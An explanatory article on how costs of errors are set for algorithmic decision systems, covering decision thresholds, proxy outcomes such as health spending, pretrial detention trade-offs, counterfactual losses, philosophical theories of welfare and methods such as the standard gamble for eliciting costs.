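# Putting numbers on good and bad algorithmic outcomes: asking people for costs or inferring them from data

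## How costs enter a learned system

A learned system is a computer program that picks up its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Many such programs now make or influence decisions about people, such as who gets a blood test, who gets a loan, and which posts appear at the top of a feed. These decisions can go wrong in more than one way, and some errors are usually worse than others, so whoever builds or runs the system needs numbers for how good or bad each result is. They can ask people for those numbers or infer them from what people and institutions have already done.

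When a patient arrives at an emergency department with chest pain, software can read the electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity, and estimate the probability that the patient is having a heart attack. Champetier, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm for the early diagnosis*, ran one such program, AiTiA MI, on the stored ECGs of 12,630 European patients. The program has two cut-offs. Patients with a probability below 2% are cleared, those at 41.8% or more count as likely heart attacks, and those in between stay under observation.

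Suppose a hospital had to choose a single threshold, either 2% or 41.8%, above which the software raises an alarm. In one group of 5,031 patients in the study, about 965 had a heart attack. The 2% threshold would have missed 23 of these and set off about 3,380 false alarms, while the 41.8% threshold would have missed about 474 and set off 475 false alarms. The patients and the probabilities are the same in both cases. A better program would shrink the trade-off, but would not remove it unless its predictions were perfect.

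Which line is better depends on how bad it is to send someone home with a heart attack, compared with keeping a healthy person in for tests. According to *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk*, a false alarm can lead to costly, invasive and unnecessary procedures. Patients whose acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a condition close to one) goes unnoticed die at nearly twice the rate of those admitted to hospital. Champetier and colleagues leave the choice to "local risk tolerance", so in practice somebody has to put a number on how bad each mistake is.

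### From four costs to one threshold

An *outcome* is what happens to people as a result of the system's decision, such as a death at home. It differs from a prediction, such as a 30% chance of a heart attack. A *false positive* means acting on a case that did not call for action, here an alarm for a patient without a heart attack. A *false negative* means failing to act on a case that did call for action. A *cost* is a number for how bad an outcome is relative to others, and a benefit is a negative cost. The unit need not be money. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives wasted time and the severity of an illness as alternatives.

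Each combination of the two possible decisions and two possible truths has a cost, and a grid of these four costs is called a *cost matrix*. In the symbols below, the first digit is the decision (1 for an alarm, 0 for none) and the second is the truth (1 for a heart attack, 0 for none). The numbers are illustrative.

| | No heart attack | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | $C_{00}$ = 0 | $C_{01}$ = 9 (false negative) |
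| Alarm | $C_{10}$ = 1 (false positive) | $C_{11}$ = 0 |

Let $p$ be the probability of a heart attack. The *expected cost* of a decision is the average of its two possible costs, each weighted by how likely it is:

- alarm: $p\,C_{11} + (1-p)\,C_{10}$
- no alarm: $p\,C_{01} + (1-p)\,C_{00}$

The alarm is the right choice when its expected cost is no higher than that of staying silent. Moving the terms in $(1-p)$ to one side and the terms in $p$ to the other turns this into

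$$(1-p)(C_{10}-C_{00}) \le p\,(C_{01}-C_{11}),$$

and solving for $p$ gives the *decision threshold*. The system should act when $p$ is at least

$$c = \frac{C_{10}-C_{00}}{C_{10}+C_{01}-C_{00}-C_{11}}.$$

The derivation assumes that a mistake always costs more than the correct decision in the same case. Elkan points out that if a false alarm cost less than correctly staying silent, the best policy would be to raise the alarm for everybody, whatever the ECG showed.

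With the numbers in the grid, $c = 1/(1+9) = 0.1$. For a patient at $p = 0.3$, the expected cost is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for an alarm and 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 for silence, so the software should raise the alarm even though the patient is probably fine. At $p = 0.05$, the expected costs are 0.95 for an alarm and 0.45 for silence, so the software should stay silent. At $p = 0.1$, both expected costs are 0.9.

The four costs enter the formula for the threshold $c$ only as two differences, the extra cost of a false alarm over correct silence and the extra cost of a miss over a correct alarm. Multiplying both differences by the same number doesn't change $c$, so $c$ depends only on their ratio. This *cost ratio*, $r$, is the number of false positives that are as bad as one false negative, and it gives a threshold of $1/(1+r)$. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference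 Learning*, prove that any reasonable cost matrix is equivalent, for choosing a decision rule, to one with zeros for the correct decisions, $c$ for a false positive and $1-c$ for a false negative. The zero for a correctly spotted heart attack therefore doesn't imply that a heart attack is harmless. The suffering it causes whether or not it is spotted counts in both cells of the right-hand column, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

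The reduction works for choosing between decisions but not for adding up what they cost, as an example from Elkan shows. A public set of German loan data came with a cost matrix that charges 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. The 1 is a missed profit. But a bank that refuses a loan ends up with the same cash whoever the applicant was, so both refusals should have the same cost if all four entries are measured from the same baseline. A bank with one customer for each entry in the matrix loses 4 overall, and a bank with four customers who all borrow and repay gains 4, a difference of 8. The published matrix gives a difference of 6. Under both the published matrix and a corrected one, the bank should refuse a loan when the probability of default is above 1/6, because the correction changes both entries for applicants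 who would repay by the same amount.

Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit-card example, the company loses 20 dollars through customer annoyance when it refuses a legitimate purchase and gains 20 dollars when it refuses a fraudulent one. If it approves a purchase, it loses the whole amount if the purchase is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if the purchase is legitimate. Under the formula, the company should refuse a 10-dollar purchase once the probability of fraud reaches about 40%, and a 1,000-dollar purchase at just under 4%.

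The rule assumes that $p$ is accurate, but it may not be. In both European groups, AiTiA MI's probabilities above about 20% were too high, so a hospital with a threshold in that range would have to correct them before applying the rule.

The grid fits less well where the decision changes what the system predicts. Software doesn't change whether a patient is having a heart attack, but a released defendant may commit a crime that detention would have prevented. Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, object that a standard loss (their word for cost) counts only what happened under the judge's decision, and leaves out whether a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble if released. They study losses that add a term for what would have happened under each alternative. With two options, these always reduce to a standard loss, but with three, such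 as release, electronic monitoring and detention, the best policy under them can be one that no standard loss would select.

### Accuracy as a choice of costs

If both kinds of mistake have a cost of 1, the threshold is 0.5. Much of machine learning adopts this setting without discussion, because accuracy, the share of cases a system gets right, counts every mistake the same. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) state in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that accuracy equals 1 minus twice the expected cost at $c = 1/2$. They remark that using accuracy in criminal sentencing would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. They also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, ICML (general machine learning) and FAccT (fairness and accountability), accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers.

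For the hospital, setting the costs equal reverses which line is better. The line at 41.8% then wins, with about 950 mistakes (81% accuracy) against about 3,400 (32%) for the line at 2%. If a missed heart attack counts as 9 false alarms, the line at 2% wins, with a total cost of roughly 3,590 against 4,740. The two tie when a miss is as bad as about 6.4 false alarms. Anyone who reports plain accuracy here is treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, probably without noticing.

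Accuracy is a worse measure when the condition is rare. *Predicting Occlusion Myocardial Infarctions in the Emergency Department Using Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study, covers 24,511 chest-pain patients at five Swedish hospitals, of whom 467 (1.9%) had a heart attack caused by a blocked coronary artery. Software that never raised an alarm would be right about 98% of the time. The study's own model caught 62% of these heart attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the other patients, which gives it a lower accuracy of about 96.7%.

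Switching to another measure doesn't avoid the issue. In *Never Mind the Metrics—What About the Uncertainty?*, Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022) note that different measures rank the same classifiers differently, and that the best choice of measure depends on what the classifier is for.

### Where costs go in

Engineers can bring costs in during training by giving some cases more weight. A learning algorithm adjusts a model to reduce its errors on past cases, so errors on the heavier cases count for more. Elkan proves that an algorithm with a built-in threshold of 0.5 will behave as though the threshold were $c$ if engineers multiply the number of negative cases, or the weight on each, by $c/(1-c)$. In the 9-to-1 example, every patient without a heart attack would get one ninth of the usual weight. But he recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs to the finished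 model's probabilities instead, because changing the mix of cases has little effect on what the model learns with the Bayesian and decision-tree methods he examines.

In practice that means setting the threshold after training. Tian and Zhang (2018) list thresholding, sampling and weighting as ways to add costs to an algorithm that ignores them. Scikit-learn, a standard programming library for machine learning, includes a tool that tunes a trained model's threshold to given gains and costs. A hospital that changes its mind about the costs can quickly change the threshold without retraining the model, which also helps when the costs are uncertain.

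Other systems rank cases. An intensive-care unit with ten free beds takes the ten patients at the top of the list, so the number of beds sets the threshold, and costs enter through the score that orders the list. Ranking by probability is enough if missing any patient would be equally bad; otherwise, the score has to combine the probability with the size of the loss. The usual measure of a ranking, the area under the ROC curve, also contains implicit weights. Flores and colleagues, following the statistician David Hand, show that for well-calibrated scores it averages over many cost ratios, and that the model's own scores determine the weight of each ratio.

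In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and costs enter as negative rewards. A *reward* is a number the system receives after it acts, and training adjusts the system to increase the total reward over a whole sequence of actions. Wherever costs enter a system, they help little if the quantity it predicts is a poor proxy for the outcome that matters.

### Where the numbers come from

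Statisticians have long known that the formula needs costs it can't supply. In the theory of testing that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed between the wars, the investigator fixes the probability of one kind of error and makes the probability of the other as small as possible, so nobody has to assign a cost to either error. This approach is still used. AiTiA MI's developers derived its lower cut-off from a target of catching 99% of heart attacks (in Europe it caught about 97.5%), without using a cost ratio.

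In *On the Principles of Statistical Inference* (1942), the text of lectures from the year before, the Columbia University statistician Abraham Wald introduced a function that gives every possible error a weight, and he judged a procedure by its expected loss. How to choose the weights, he wrote, is "not a mathematical nor statistical" question, and the investigator has to settle it first. *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) again treated the loss as a "datum of the problem" and added the cost of gathering more observations, which for the hospital might be another blood test. Wald admitted that numerical losses can be hard to set and offered a fallback that scores every wrong decision 1 and every right one 0, which amounts to measuring accuracy. By the time of Elkan's paper, machine-learning researchers were working on the same problem as "cost-sensitive learning", and his theory also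 starts from a cost matrix that somebody has already filled in.

One way to set costs is to ask people. A *stated cost* comes from their answers to direct questions, trade-offs or comparisons. In chest-pain care, the answer is often a tolerable miss rate. According to *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk*, most emergency clinicians accept a rate below 1%, and many would set the limit under 0.5%. Grock, Celedon and Hsiao, in a letter to an urgent-care journal, cite 2018 guidelines in which the American College of Emergency Physicians accepts a 1% to 2% rate of major cardiac events within 30 days. These limits apply to a whole group of patients. If they were used as thresholds for individual patients, 1% would make one miss as bad as 99 false alarms, and 2% would make it as bad as 49. Researchers also ask people to make artificial choices, such as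 between a gamble and a sure payoff, and vary the terms to see how the choices change.

The other way is to watch what people do. An *inferred cost* is a cost that an analyst works out from observed decisions or behaviour, assuming these reflect what the actor values. The analyst uses the threshold formula in reverse, to get the cost from the threshold. If a doctor minimises expected cost by treating every patient whose chance of a heart attack is 10% or more and sending the rest home, then $c$ is 0.1. The doctor is acting as though one missed heart attack were as bad as nine false alarms, whether or not the doctor has ever thought about that ratio. Laidlaw and Russell study this problem, which they call inverse decision theory. In much the same way, analysts use an agency's allocation rules to infer how much weight it gives different people, and users' clicks to infer what they want.

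## Deciding which outcomes count

A cost ratio determines the cutoff on a list of patients ranked by risk, but it doesn't affect their order, which depends on what the software predicts. If the software is designed to predict the wrong outcome, the wrong patients will be at the top of the list, whatever the cost ratio. So somebody has to decide which outcomes to count before anyone can assign costs to them.

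### Spending in place of sickness

The best-known case is a program that American health systems used to choose patients for "care management", which gives people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the program's scores, medical records and insurance claims for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the scheme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

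The program used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs that year. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients.

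The gap arises because health systems spend about $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The paper lists likely reasons, including discrimination, a distrust of medicine that has historical causes, and difficulties with transport, work and childcare. Whatever the reasons, a model that forecasts spending accurately will rank Black patients too low.

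To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. Black patients' share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. It also rose at every other cut-off above the median, so the hospital couldn't have fixed the problem by moving the cut-off.

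They then trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Quantity predicted | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
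| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model does best on its own target and reasonably well on the others. The Black share of the group nearly doubles from the first row to the last, but a developer who looked only at the columns for costs and conditions might consider the choice between models minor. Doctors' discretion did not make up the difference. The patients actually enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from random selection among patients with similar scores.

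After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. New York State regulators opened an inquiry into UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software.

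Later research examines how such errors affect the rest of a model's design. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) stresses that a proxy often differs systematically from the real outcome, as arrests differ from crimes. Extra information can therefore make a model worse. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, adding a defendant's address will improve predictions of arrest but may worsen predictions of crime. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in recommender systems, which predict clicks when the aim is to identify preferences.

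The replacement for a bad proxy is usually another proxy, though a better one. The count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, so it misses illness in people who rarely see a doctor. Obermeyer's team partly addressed this with laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which also showed Black patients to be sicker at any given score. Sickness is itself a proxy for how much a patient would benefit from extra care. A care programme should go to the people it would help most, and health systems assume that these are the people with the greatest needs. That assumption would be wrong for a patient who is too ill for extra appointments to make any difference.

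### Harms missing from the list

A system can also predict one outcome well but leave out another that matters just as much. In New York City, judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and for years the law required them to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. Suppose a system assigns a cost to missed court dates but none to detention. In the threshold formula, $C_{10}$ then equals $C_{00}$ and the threshold $c$ is 0, so the system would detain everyone.

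Designers avoid this absurd result by fixing the number of people in jail and having the system choose whom to detain. That still treats every detention as equally bad, when some do more harm than others. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, even a short stay can make people lose their job or home, or interrupt their medication. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) compared defendants in Philadelphia and Miami who were assigned by chance to stricter or more lenient judges. Detention made defendants more likely to be convicted, mainly because more of them pleaded guilty, and less likely to hold a formal job later.

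A judge may care about outcomes that the algorithm doesn't predict, and then comparing the two on the predicted outcome alone will make the algorithm look better than it is. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues call this error *omitted payoff bias* in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018).

| | Chance of missing court | Cost of detention |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant A (would lose a job) | 30% | 2 |
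| Defendant B (has no job to lose) | 25% | 1 |

An algorithm that minimises missed court dates detains A. The expected cost is 4.5, with 2 for A's detention and 2.5 for the risk that B doesn't turn up. If a judge detains B instead, the expected cost is 4, with 1 for B's detention and 3 for the risk that A doesn't turn up. The algorithm's decision is worse on total cost, even though it results in fewer expected missed dates (0.25 compared with 0.30).

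This matters because the New York study found a large gain. In one simulation, an algorithm jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime, which here mostly means failing to appear in court. If the judges were pursuing other goals, some of that gain might not be real. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked other outcomes that judges might care about, such as violent crime and the racial make-up of the jail population, and found that the algorithm could improve on those too. This covers the obvious alternatives, but nobody can check outcomes that the courts didn't record.

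Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, analyzed the same records but counted both the cost of detaining a person who would have come to court and the cost of releasing a person who wouldn't. They let the relative size of these costs vary with a defendant's race and with either age or the seriousness of the charge. Even so, they concluded that at least 20% of the 25 busiest judges systematically misjudged risk. A statistical rule did at least as well as those judges under a range of assumptions about how bad detention is.

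They also describe a case that would undermine the finding. The data don't include family circumstances, such as whether a defendant is married. If these circumstances made a defendant more likely to miss court and also made detention more harmful, a judge who released that defendant would look mistaken despite weighing the costs correctly. The defendants in the table above fit this pattern, because detention would harm the riskier one more.

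### What would have happened otherwise

Suppose a patient dies after receiving an experimental drug. The medical principle "do no harm" suggests that the death is worse if the patient would have lived without the drug, because killing a patient seems worse than failing to save one. To express that view, the cost has to depend on both what happened with the drug and what would have happened without it. Koch and Imai study costs of this kind, called *counterfactual losses*.

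Nobody ever sees the same patient's outcome both with and without the drug. If 60% of patients in a large trial survive with the drug and 50% survive without it, very different populations could have produced those figures. The table shows two extremes, counting each death as a loss of 1, or 2 if the drug caused it.

| | Drug kills nobody | Drug kills as many as the data allow |
|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 50% | 10% |
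| Survive only with the drug | 10% | 50% |
| Survive only without the drug | 0% | 40% |
| Die either way | 40% | 0% |
| **Expected cost of treating everyone** | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **Expected cost of treating nobody** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Doctors should use the drug in the first population and withhold it in the second. A bigger trial wouldn't help, because each patient would still get only one of the two options. Statisticians say the expected cost isn't *identified*, meaning that several values of it fit the data.

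In work first posted in 2025, Koch and Imai prove exactly when this obstacle goes away. They assume that past decisions were as good as random among people with the same recorded characteristics, and that every option had some chance of being chosen. Under those assumptions, researchers can learn the difference in expected cost between any two policies from data if and only if the loss is *additive*. An additive loss is a sum of separate terms, each of which depends on the decision and just one of the possible outcomes, plus an optional term that doesn't depend on the decision. The double cost for killing a patient makes the loss non-additive because it applies only to a particular combination of outcomes, death with the drug and survival without it.

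A penalty for needless treatment passes the test. Suppose every death costs 1 and treating someone who would have survived anyway costs an extra 0.3. Half of all patients survive without the drug in both populations, so treating everyone has an expected cost of 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55 in both. Treating nobody still costs 0.5, so the drug is now the worse choice by 0.05. But an ordinary cost matrix can give the same answer. If the hospital drops the penalty and instead credits itself with 0.3 for every patient who survives untreated, treating everyone costs 0.40 and treating nobody costs 0.35, which is again a gap of 0.05. An additive loss can always be rewritten this way with two options, but not always with three, as the last section noted.

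An invented example shows how it can fail. A judge can release a defendant, order electronic monitoring, or detain the defendant. A crime has a cost of 100, monitoring 45 and detention 55. Of the defendants, 60% would commit a crime if released, and none can if detained. The judge also regrets detaining anyone whom monitoring would have kept from committing a crime, and adds 10 to the cost of each such detention.

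| | Release | Monitor | Detain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring would keep 80% crime-free | 60 | 65 | 63 | Release |
| Monitoring would keep 40% crime-free | 60 | 105 | 59 | Detain |

No ordinary cost matrix can produce the rankings in both rows. The result of release is the same in both rows, and so is the result of detention. A judge who looked only at what actually happens would therefore rank them the same way both times. The ranking flips because of how well monitoring would have worked, although the judge doesn't choose monitoring in either row. Some readers will see this as sensible regard for the defendant, while others will find it odd that an unused option changes the ranking of the other two.

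Gelman and Mikhaeil raise the same worry with an example about Russian roulette, which *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) discusses. A player must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose being saved by choosing the safer gun counts for half as much as being saved by choosing the other. If the two guns' results are independent, the probability that the safer gun spares a player whom the other would have killed is 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42, which counts as 3/42. The probability of the reverse is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42, which counts in full. A rule that uses these weights therefore recommends the more dangerous gun.

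Koch and colleagues reply by applying the same numbers to a judge's decision about cash bail. Suppose 6/7 of defendants avoid rearrest under bail and 5/6 avoid it if released without bail, and that bail prevents rearrest for about 14% of defendants and causes it for about 12%. A judge who thinks harm done by the state is worse than harm the state fails to prevent could reasonably prefer release. Koch and colleagues also prove that such preferences satisfy a version of the standard axioms of rational choice, as long as the preferences cover everything that could have happened as well as what did.

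The proof shows that the rule is consistent, but a consistent rule can still be a bad one. Anyone forced to play would pick the safer gun, and a patient may prefer the drug with the better survival rate, whatever the doctor feels about causing a death. A counterfactual loss can reflect a decision-maker's scruples at the expense of the people the decision affects. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what makes an outcome good for those people.

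### Preferences, welfare and objective goods

Philosophers use *welfare* for how well a person's life goes for that person, and they disagree about what it consists of. In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit sorted theories of welfare into those about how life feels, those about getting what one wants, and objective list theories, on which certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. He suggested being deprived of liberty as one of the bad things on such a list. These theories would lead to different numbers for the harm of a week in jail. The number might depend on how miserable the week is, or on how strongly the defendant wants to be out. On an objective list theory, the loss of liberty counts even if the defendant doesn't much mind it.

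Economists and engineers tend to judge outcomes by how well they satisfy people's preferences, because surveys and observed choices provide evidence of those preferences. Judging outcomes this way also respects people's own view of their lives. Parfit objected by imagining someone who is given an addictive drug and a lifetime's supply of it. Each morning the addict wakes with an intense desire for another dose and satisfies it at once, but the drug gives no pleasure. A theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that every dose makes this life better, which is hard to believe.

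Amartya Sen argued in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) that people who have lived with hardship for a long time often adjust their desires to what seems possible, so a measure based on desire will understate how badly off they are. A similar problem arises in the health-spending case, where a patient who distrusts hospitals and stays away from them has, in one sense, got what she wanted. If that counts as success, the figures will leave out part of the gap between Black and White patients, even though patients like her still have untreated diabetes.

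A common solution is to count only the preferences that people would have if they were well informed and thinking clearly. That handles the diabetic patient, but it makes the method much less practical, since nobody can observe the choices a better-informed person would have made. People also disagree about whether some preferences, such as those based on malice, should count at all.

Outcomes can instead be judged by how they make people feel. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the standard objection. He described a machine that would give its user any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. An objective list of what is good for people easily explains the refusal, but somebody has to write the list, and the people it is applied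 to may reject it.

Public decisions may still need something like a list of outcomes that count. T. M. Scanlon argued in *Preference and Urgency* (1975) that the strength of a person's preference doesn't settle how strong a claim it gives them on others. A man might be willing to go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god, but that doesn't mean others have as much reason to help him build it as to feed him. A hospital that ranks patients by medical need applies this type of standard, and would do so even if some patients cared more about other things.

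Machine-learning researchers have begun to write welfare into their formulas without settling the argument. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy*, give the example of a school that trains a model to predict which pupils extra teaching would help to pass a leaving exam. The model doesn't ask how much each pupil would gain from passing. They propose that a system should maximise

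$$\text{welfare}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,w(x)\,u(x,y;\pi)\,],$$

where $\pi$ is the rule for allocating help, $u$ is the benefit to a pupil with characteristics $x$ and result $y$, and $w$ is a weight that a planner chooses. The symbol $u$ could stand for satisfied preferences, for happiness, or for a score on an objective list. The formula works equally well with all of them, so it gives no help in choosing.

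The choice affects how much we can conclude from a stated or inferred cost. Surveys and behaviour mostly provide evidence of preferences, and an inferred cost reflects the preferences of whoever made the decision, who may be a judge rather than the defendant. Someone who thinks welfare is more than satisfied preferences can still use these numbers, but needs a reason to believe that people in that particular case want what is good for them.

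### Harms that resist a price

Putting numbers on outcomes assumes that harms can be measured on one scale. Joseph Raz denied this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He called two options *incommensurable* if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good either. For example, someone might be unable to say whether a month of wrongful detention is worse than a burglary. If the two were equally bad, adding a stolen bicycle to the burglary would make it worse than the detention. If the person still can't say which is worse, the two were never equally bad, and there was no exchange rate between them to discover.

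An objection from rights goes further. Nozick held that rights limit what anyone may do and are not goods to be added up and maximised. On this view, it would be wrong to jail an innocent person even to prevent several other innocent people from being jailed. Putting a large number in the false-positive cell doesn't capture this, because a large enough benefit elsewhere would still outweigh it.

The usual reply is that anyone who acts under uncertainty has implicitly accepted an exchange rate. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, that makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so $r$ is 0.1 and a court should convict when the probability of guilt is at least 1/1.1, or about 91%. A court that accepted no risk of convicting an innocent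 person would need certainty and would convict nobody. At the other extreme, a hospital that gave a missed heart attack infinite weight would have a threshold of 0 and would admit everyone with chest pain.

The reply is right about what a working system needs, but it proves less than its defenders sometimes suggest. A threshold of 91% shows that a court behaves as though one wrongful conviction were as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, but not that this ratio is correct or that a court with a threshold of 93% has made a mistake. Raz could accept that judges have to draw the line somewhere and still deny that the value of liberty determines where, so his argument rules out presenting the number as a discovery.

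Defenders of rights can avoid putting a numerical weight on violations by forbidding any act whose chance of violating a right is above some limit. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith showed in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that such a rule can permit each of several acts but forbid them in combination. Suppose a court may convict only if the chance of innocence is below 5%, and it convicts 100 people who each have a 4% chance of being innocent. The rule permits each conviction, but if the cases are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 100 is innocent, so the rule forbids the convictions taken together.

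Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) turned the idea of a limit into a method for machine learning in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. The user writes a formula $g$ that is above zero when a model behaves unacceptably, and chooses a small probability $\delta$. The training procedure must then satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g(\text{model}) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

The procedure uses part of the data to find a promising model and the rest to test it. If the test can't show with enough confidence that the model is acceptable, the procedure returns no model. The researchers tried it on predicting students' grades without favouring men or women, and on setting insulin doses for simulated patients with diabetes without making dangerously low blood sugar more common.

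This has an advantage over a cost matrix. Saying how many hours of high blood sugar are as bad as one episode of low blood sugar may be much harder for a doctor than saying that a new dosing rule mustn't cause more such episodes than the current one. The user still has to supply numbers, including the level of harm at which $g$ crosses zero and the value of $\delta$. $\delta$ limits the chance of ending up with an unacceptable model, not the chance that a given patient comes to harm. Setting it to zero would usually mean never getting a model, since no finite amount of data gives certainty.

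A limit also implies a cost ratio between errors wherever it changes a decision. If the hospital from the last section may miss no more than 5% of heart attacks, it has to choose the 2% threshold over the 41.8% one. It then accepts about 6.4 more false alarms for every extra heart attack it catches. The two thresholds tie when a missed heart attack is counted as about 6.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

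With the same 5% limit, a hospital where heart attacks are rarer would set off more false alarms for each extra heart attack it caught. A limit holds the rate of harm steady but lets this trade-off vary from place to place, and a cost ratio does the reverse. A hospital that has promised its patients a certain level of safety has reason to prefer the limit. A hospital that has a fixed budget for tests and wants them to do the most good across several sites should use the ratio.

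## Methods for asking people about costs

A hospital that decides to use a cost ratio can ask doctors or patients to name the ratio directly, or ask them easier questions and calculate it from their answers. The easier questions require the analyst to assume more about how people arrive at an answer.

### Asking for the number itself

The simplest method is to ask people to rate each harm. A researcher might ask how bad it is, on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 100 (the worst harm imaginable), to send home a patient who is having a heart attack, and then how bad it is to keep a healthy patient overnight for tests. If the answers are 90 and 10, the cost ratio is 9 and the decision threshold is 1/(1+9), or 10%. The questions take seconds to answer, but the ratio is meaningful only if the respondent means that the first harm is nine times as bad as the second. A respondent who uses the scale only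 to rank harms could just as easily have answered 90 and 30, which would make the threshold 25%.

When researchers ask people how much unfairness they would tolerate in a model, the answers vary and can be hard to compare. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 people without specialist training set their own limits on three families of fairness measures, and no two of them chose exactly the same limits for all three. Participants in *I think this is fair* (2025) also chose different limits, though consistently strict ones. A 5% limit can be easy to meet on one measure and very hard on another, so two people who give the same number for different measures may not be equally strict. The researchers suggest converting all the measures to one scale first.

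A trade-off question asks for the cost ratio directly, without a scale: "How many extra false alarms would you accept to catch one more heart attack?" A respondent who says 20 has chosen a threshold of 1/21, or about 4.8%. Respondents have to picture both harms and think about extra errors instead of totals, and the second part is easy to get wrong. In the European ECG study, the 2% threshold sets off about 3.6 false alarms for every heart attack it catches, so someone happy with that threshold might answer "4". But compared with the 41.8% threshold, each extra heart attack it catches brings about 6.4 extra false alarms. An analyst who treated the 4 as the cost ratio would therefore pick the 41.8% threshold, even though the respondent preferred the 2% one.

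Many people find it hard to say how much worse one error is than another, even when they understand the question. In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) asked ten people whether it was worse to miss cancers or to alarm healthy patients, and how many times worse. All ten knew which was worse, but none could give a number with full confidence.

### Gambles and lost years

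Health economists have long asked people to make choices instead. The *standard gamble* comes from the theory of rational choice in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Suppose a missed heart attack can leave a patient with heart failure, a weakness of the heart. The respondent chooses between living with heart failure for life and taking a hypothetical treatment that restores full health with probability $q$ and otherwise kills immediately. The researcher raises or lowers $q$ until the respondent has no preference between the two.

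Suppose the respondent is indifferent between the gamble and life with heart failure at $q = 0.9$. If full health is worth 1 and death is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so life with heart failure must also be worth 0.9. Its cost is therefore 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the cost of death.

The hospital must then convert this cost of an illness into the cost of a mistake. Suppose that, for every 100 heart attacks the software misses, 2 more patients die and 20 more develop heart failure than if it had caught them. With death costing 1 and heart failure 0.1, a miss costs 0.02 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.04 more than a catch. Another gamble can give the cost of a false alarm. If the respondent would accept at most a 1 in 1,000 risk of death to avoid a night in hospital and an invasive test, a false alarm costs 0.001. The cost ratio is 0.04/0.001 = 40, and the threshold is 1/41,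 or about 2.4%.

These figures are invented, but they show a weakness in the method. If the respondent had said 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000, the ratio would have been 20 and the threshold 4.8%. So the threshold can double because a respondent failed to distinguish between two risks that both feel close to zero.

The *time trade-off*, which George Torrance and colleagues introduced in 1972, leaves out the probabilities. The respondent compares ten years with heart failure to a shorter life in full health, and the researcher changes the length of the shorter life until the two seem equally good. If that happens at nine years, a year with heart failure is worth 9/10 of a healthy year, so its cost is 0.1, the same as in the gamble.

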